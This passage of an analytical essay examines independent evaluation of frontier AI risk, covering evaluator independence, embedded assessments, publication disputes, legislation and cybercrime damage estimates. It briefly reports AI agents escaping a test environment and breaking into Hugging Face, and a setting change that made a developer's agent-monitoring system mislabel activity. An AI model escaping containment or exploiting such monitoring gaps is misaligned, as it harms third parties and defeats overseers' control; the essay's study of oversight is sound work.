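If one team makes its own measurement of the model, the correlation between the two estimates falls to 0.67, and if it also uses its own test, to 0.41. If it instead keeps the shared measurement and test but finds its own baseline data, the correlation falls to 0.33. By the effective-number formula, the two estimates would then be worth about 1.5 independent ones, compared with 1.15 at the start. Access to the model, which developers and evaluators argue about most, could therefore be one of the less valuable conditions for estimating epidemic risk, which depends heavily on how many people would attack.

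The calculation assumes that each replacement is as good as what it replaces, which is a strong assumption for a new test. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, argue that a test's credibility should depend on evidence of what it can measure, and not only on who wrote it or how many people use it. Their example is the American nuclear regulator, whose guidance calls for comparing computer models of reactors with experimental data. The closest equivalent for the biology benchmarks is Active Site's laboratory trial, and few other misuse tests have had any such check.

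Recruiting separate experts is also difficult. Kalkar and colleagues report that the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with developers' staff and contractors. These people often know one another and think about AI risk in similar ways, which could produce what other researchers have called an ideological "monoculture". Asking for estimates before anyone opens a system card keeps the card from setting the starting point, but it doesn't remove these shared ties and views. Some forensic laboratories similarly have examiners record what they see in a crime-scene sample before they look at the suspect's.

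An independent estimate would require funding that gives the evaluator no reason to favor the developer. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid rating agencies to grade their securities, and a bank that didn't get the top grade from one agency could go to another. An AI evaluator that depends on repeat business from developers has the same reason to be lenient. Funding that a developer cannot take back only partly solves this problem. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals about posts the company removed, but the board still relies on Meta for further payments. A repeat of the laboratory trial could also depend on developers' money, since their industry body helped pay for the first one.

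### What access provides, and on whose terms

Deep access improves the evidence, but developers grant it on their own terms. Outsiders without access are freer to publish and know less.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two recent visits as the first embedded assessments, in which independent evaluators work inside a developer with access similar to an employee's. In one of them, in March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks testing part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. Changing a single setting made the system mislabel an agent's activity, which made the monitoring much less likely to cover that activity. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, so an analyst using the public product would have been very unlikely to find it.

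The other visit followed an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, another safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. There was so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information except an agreed description of the visit's scope and terms.

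Voluntary access can also distort the evidence before an evaluator arrives. Charnock and colleagues note that developers may be more willing to commission a one-off review when they expect a good result. Suppose half of all safety systems are sound, and developers invite reviewers to 90% of the sound ones and 30% of the others. Even if every reviewer is accurate and publishes everything, 75% of the published reviews will describe sound systems. A fixed schedule of reviews or unannounced visits, like those nuclear and food inspectors make, would correct this, but access and freedom to publish do not.

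Both visits concerned how developers control their own AI agents, not misuse by outsiders. Embedded evaluators could still supply evidence that misuse estimates lack. Charnock and colleagues say the documents evaluators might see include test transcripts and records of how developers drew out a model's abilities. An evaluator with such access at Anthropic could recheck the marking of its virus protocol trials, but would learn little about how many people want to cause an epidemic.

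### Three proposals for outside scrutiny

Three papers from 2026 propose ways to get better evidence out of developers. The table sets out their main differences.

| | Brundage and colleagues, January | Charnock and colleagues, September | Kalkar and colleagues, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders' task | Verify the developer's safety claims and check its practices against standards | Assess risks from the developer's own use of AI | Verify that a particular AI tool meets set requirements in a particular use |
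| Access | Deep and secure, in proportion to the confidence sought | Continuous, equal to that of comparable employees | Set by the evaluator, approved by an oversight body, with binding arbitration |
| Money | Search urgently for alternatives to payment by the developer | No significant commercial ties, and no pay that depends on the result | A compulsory fund that collects fees and assigns evaluators |
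| What the public sees | A summary or redacted report | A detailed report at least every three months | A short formal statement and combined findings |

Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance for audits of AI developers. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and auditors could rule out serious deception only at the highest. The paper recommends that all frontier developers start at the lowest level, which matches the best of current practice. It judges that the top two are not yet feasible, so by its account today's auditors cannot rule out that a developer has misled them. It would also let auditors choose their own measures instead of only confirming the company's, which would give audits some independence.

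Charnock and colleagues are more optimistic about what evaluators can do now. They recommend that developers start hosting embedded assessments immediately, and would let a developer redact sensitive information but not findings that are merely unfavourable. The evaluator would tell readers whether any redaction affects the conclusions. Four people worked on both this paper and the one by Brundage and colleagues, so the two papers' support for deep access does not come from separate groups.

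Kalkar and colleagues warn of capture, in which overseers come to serve the companies they oversee, and see the growing enthusiasm for embedded evaluators as an early sign of it. They argue that as long as developers choose the evaluator and set the terms, the evaluation mainly answers the developers' questions. They think the focus on catastrophic risks is also partly the developers' agenda, and that it draws attention away from more common harms. They propose independent verification organisations, licensed outside bodies that would check AI systems against set requirements.

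Their warning is persuasive about who chooses and pays the evaluators, but weaker as an argument against working inside a company. An evaluator assigned and paid by an independent fund could also work in Anthropic's offices, and would probably learn more there. Their plan would also leave outside risk analysts with less to read, because the full report would go only to the company, the oversight body and, where necessary, a regulator or court. Charnock and colleagues would publish the detailed findings and the evidence for them.

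None of the three proposals would by itself produce a new estimate of the chance of an attack. If an auditor verifies that a developer ran its tests properly, the results are more trustworthy, but an analyst still has to estimate the risk from them.

### The dispute over publication

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting an outside review team with continuing access. The team would have desks, company laptops and permissions like those of Anthropic's internal risk teams. OpenAI's Sam Altman then promised evaluators access like that of employees too. Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said they should have "editorial independence".

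In private negotiations, however, both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish and were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, according to two people familiar with the talks cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026). By 8 October, one person said, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on. The companies feared that findings could reveal trade secrets and that evaluators could carry information to rivals.

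Anthropic told Reuters that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it kept the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said that it did not want the right to approve full reports, that it normally redacts confidential information, and that evaluators may disclose whether it made major redactions.

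Readers can allow for a marked redaction in a report, but not for a report that was never published because approval was withheld. Even marked redactions are a problem when the confidential detail is also the evidence, and a person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that this can happen.

One measure under discussion would bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would protect trade secrets and keep one evaluator's blind spots from affecting the findings on both companies. But nobody would see two developers' systems side by side, so comparisons would depend on reports by different people.

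Anthropic named Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, as its first embedded evaluator in September, with the details of access and reporting still unsettled. RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки* (2026), a Ukrainian account of the Reuters story, adds that more than 200 researchers have signed an open letter calling for full independence, broad access and protection from retaliation. It also reports that OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of the final report on the Hugging Face incident and removed non-public information, though the researchers maintained that the main conclusions were unaffected.

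At the end of September, the White House and several AI companies signed a voluntary accord that provides for independent reviews but, according to RBC-Ukraine, gives no clear instructions for conducting them. On 15 October Anthropic promised evaluators enough access to "meaningfully evaluate risks", but Kalkar and colleagues call this promise vague. Until the contracts are public, outsiders can't tell how much of the September commitments remains.

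### What the law requires

Three legal measures bear on outside evaluation, and they require quite different things.

| Measure | What it requires | New evidence about risk? |
|---|---|---|
| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Developers that sign it ensure that qualified independent evaluators test their models | Yes, new test results |
| Illinois SB 315, enacted July 2026 | Large frontier developers hire a third party each year, from 2028, to audit their compliance | Only what the audit turns up |
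| California SB 813, enacted September 2026 | Verification organisations that want state recognition show expertise, independence and documented methods | No, since developers need not use them |

None of these provisions calls for a new outside estimate of how likely misuse is or how much harm it would do. The EU code comes closest, because it requires outsiders to run tests, not just read the developer's. Those tests would give an analyst a second score to put into a risk model, but not the model's other inputs.

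The Illinois law also requires large developers to publish how they use third parties to assess the potential for catastrophic risks. The provision doesn't specify what the assessors must produce, so it doesn't guarantee an outside estimate. The annual audit covers compliance with the law, so an auditor could find that a company followed every procedure it had published and still think the company's view of the risk was badly wrong.

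Other American measures are similar. Connecticut is starting a pilot in which up to five approved organisations assess AI systems against state standards. The FRONTIER AI Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require licensed organisations to check twice a year that large developers are reducing catastrophic risks. Lawmakers seem to want assurance that companies keep their promises, which is reasonable, but these measures don't require anyone to estimate how large the risk is.

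### Evidence from governments and victims

Government institutes can run tests that no developer designed. In one kind, an AI model tries to attack a simulated computer network called a cyber range. Folkerts and colleagues (2026), of the UK's AI Security Institute, built a range modelled on a corporate network, in which a full attack takes 32 steps. Anterola and colleagues consider it the best public proxy for a model's ability to carry out a long attack without human help. The steps in the range are connected, whereas Cybench consists of separate puzzles, so the two tests are probably inaccurate in different ways.

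They also caution that the range does not directly measure how often real attacks would succeed. To keep results comparable, every test begins with the same way into the network. Real criminals have several, such as tricking an employee with a phishing email or exploiting a flaw in the software:

chance of getting in = 1 − (1 − chance by phishing) × (1 − chance through a flaw)

In a hypothetical example, an attacker has a 30% chance of getting in through phishing and an independent 20% chance through another route, for a combined chance of 44%. If AI makes phishing emails convincing enough to raise the 30% to 50%, the combined chance rises to 60%. The range would miss that increase.

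Institutes also depend on developers for early access. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute. The institute can still test the public version, but with the same limits as any other outsider. Semafor also reported that US officials had told a few companies that the government would not publish its framework for voluntary reviews. Even a test that is entirely independent of the developer may be of little use to outside analysts if they can't find out what it measured.

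Reports from crime victims don't depend on developers' system cards. A firm that pays a ransom knows what it lost, whatever OpenAI or Anthropic publishes. In 2024, the FBI received 859,532 complaints reporting $16.6 billion in losses, an average of about $19,000 each. But many victims never complain, and those who do can rarely tell whether the criminal used AI. So although these reports are good evidence for the baseline, they are a poor way to estimate how much AI adds to it.

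Large surveys also reach victims who never complained. *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs*, a 2026 report for GovAI by Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, reviews 27 earlier estimates, which ranged from tens of billions to tens of trillions of dollars. It then builds a new estimate from three sources. An American survey of individuals, scaled up to the world, gives about $200 billion a year in direct losses. A British government survey of businesses, also scaled up, gives another $200 billion in losses and response costs. Security spending adds about $100 billion. The total is $500 billion, with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion, excluding stolen intellectual property and damage to reputations.

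No part of this total comes from an AI developer, which makes it one of the most independent inputs available. But the three sources are less separate than they look, because $400 billion of the total depends on scaling up from two rich countries. If people and firms elsewhere lose a quarter less than the scaling implies, and the two countries are a small part of the total, the estimate falls to about $400 billion.

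### Why a rise caused by AI would not show

If AI increased cybercrime by 20%, annual losses would rise by about $100 billion. According to GovAI's researchers, that is enough to reach the level at which some companies say extra safeguards are necessary. Criminals could cause that increase by carrying out familiar attacks more efficiently. But the 90% range for total annual losses is $900 billion wide, nine times the increase, so researchers could not tell a true total of $600 billion from one of $500 billion.

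That comparison slightly overstates the difficulty, because the trend in cybercrime may be more reliable than the total. Surveys repeated every year with the same method will repeat many of the same errors, and these partly cancel in the change from one year to the next. In the same way, a bathroom scale that always reads five kilos too high can still measure a two-kilo gain correctly.

Even a reliable trend would not show what caused it. Cybercrime changes from year to year for many reasons, and victims' willingness to report it and the definitions of the crimes change too. Suppose damage would have grown by 5% to 25% without AI. If the measured rise were 20%, AI could have added nothing or a good deal. Defenders use AI too, so total damage could stay flat while better defences offset a large rise in attacks.

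GovAI's researchers conclude that investigators could not directly detect incremental increases in damage, and suggest looking for more specific signs. Investigators could check malware samples for AI-written code, follow what criminals say about AI tools on their forums, and watch whether fraud operations hire fewer people. These signs would not give a total, but they are more closely tied to AI use than a damage figure is, and investigators can look for them without a developer's permission.

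AI could add damage that can't be seen in the statistics, which is a good reason to keep making risk models. It also means that a flat or rising damage figure is poor evidence of whether a developer's warnings were exaggerated. Companies' frameworks mostly concern single catastrophic events, so ten thousand extra frauds could add up to $100 billion in damage without any of them crossing a threshold.

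### Two estimates whose agreement would count

A single team can't easily have both deep access and full freedom. Two teams could divide the problem, one working with developers and the other without, so that each avoids the other's main weakness.

The two teams would first have to agree on what to estimate, since the existing figures for epidemics cover different events. A good subject is yearly damage from ransomware at firms with 75 to 250 employees in one country, with and without a named AI model. SaferAI has already modelled attacks on firms of that size. These attacks are common enough to provide a real baseline, and later surveys of victims could show how accurately both teams had estimated the total.

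| | Team with access | Team without access |
|---|---|---|
| AI model | The developer's version without safeguards | The released version, and models with published weights |
| Test | A cyber range | A trial in which people with limited skills attack a practice network |
| Baseline | Insurance claims | A survey of victims |
| Experts' briefing | Includes developers' test results | Excludes all developers' material |
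| Main weakness | The developer decides what the team can see | Safeguards may hide what the model can do |

To keep the two teams comparable, the organisers should recruit one pool of experts, assign them to the teams at random and forbid contact between the teams until both have finished. The experts who worked without the developers' material can then see it and answer again.

Each team would write down its plan before testing, as Kalkar and colleagues recommend for all evaluations, and report planned tests separately from anything it tried later. It would then deposit its figure, range and calculation with a third party before seeing the other team's. Both teams should be free to report that the evidence is insufficient. Otherwise, a team that lacked crucial information would have to make up a number, and a developer could gain by withholding that information.

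The organisers also need to say in advance what will count as agreement. Suppose they require the two teams' central estimates to be within a factor of two of each other, and each team's estimate is typically off by a factor of two, independently of the other's. If the errors are roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, two sound estimates would agree about 52% of the time, while a sound estimate and one with an additional tenfold error would agree only about 5% of the time.

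| Situation | Agreement if neither has the tenfold error | Agreement if the error is present | Weight of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical error of twofold, one team has the tenfold error | 52% | 5% | 11 |
| Typical error of fourfold, one team has the tenfold error | 28% | 14% | 2 |
| Typical error of twofold, both teams have the tenfold error | 52% | 52% | 1 |

The last row shows why the teams need to be separate. If both make the same tenfold mistake, they agree exactly as often as two teams without it would. The middle row shows that separation is not enough, because imprecise estimates can't confirm much even when they have nothing in common.

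After the exchange, each team would publish its original figures, any revisions, and a list of where every input came from. If both teams took an input from the same source, their agreement would not confirm that input, and the provenance check would show how much of each result depends on it. If an input is too dangerous or confidential to publish, an outside referee could see both lists and report only whether the source is the same.

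If the two figures disagree, the teams can exchange inputs one at a time and recalculate. Suppose the team with access estimates $60 million and the other estimates $20 million, but the second team's estimate rises to $50 million when it uses the first team's test result. Most of the gap would then come from the difference in how capable each team measured the model to be, and the obvious next step would be to check whether safeguards had hidden some of that ability from the second team.

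Kalkar and colleagues' proposed fund could pay for this, since it would set aside money for replication that neither the companies nor the original evaluators could veto. The trial with people would cost much more than the human estimates, which cost about $10,000 for SaferAI's ransomware model.

The design would work less well for epidemics, because both teams would have to estimate the number of attackers from the same few historical cases. The teams could instead estimate something narrower, such as how much an AI model raises novices' chance of completing a set of harmless laboratory tasks. Two laboratories with separate staff, funding and tasks could each run a trial and register the result before comparing. If the results agreed, they would be good evidence of how much the model helps novices with laboratory work, but they would not reduce the uncertainty about how many people would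 use that help for an attack.
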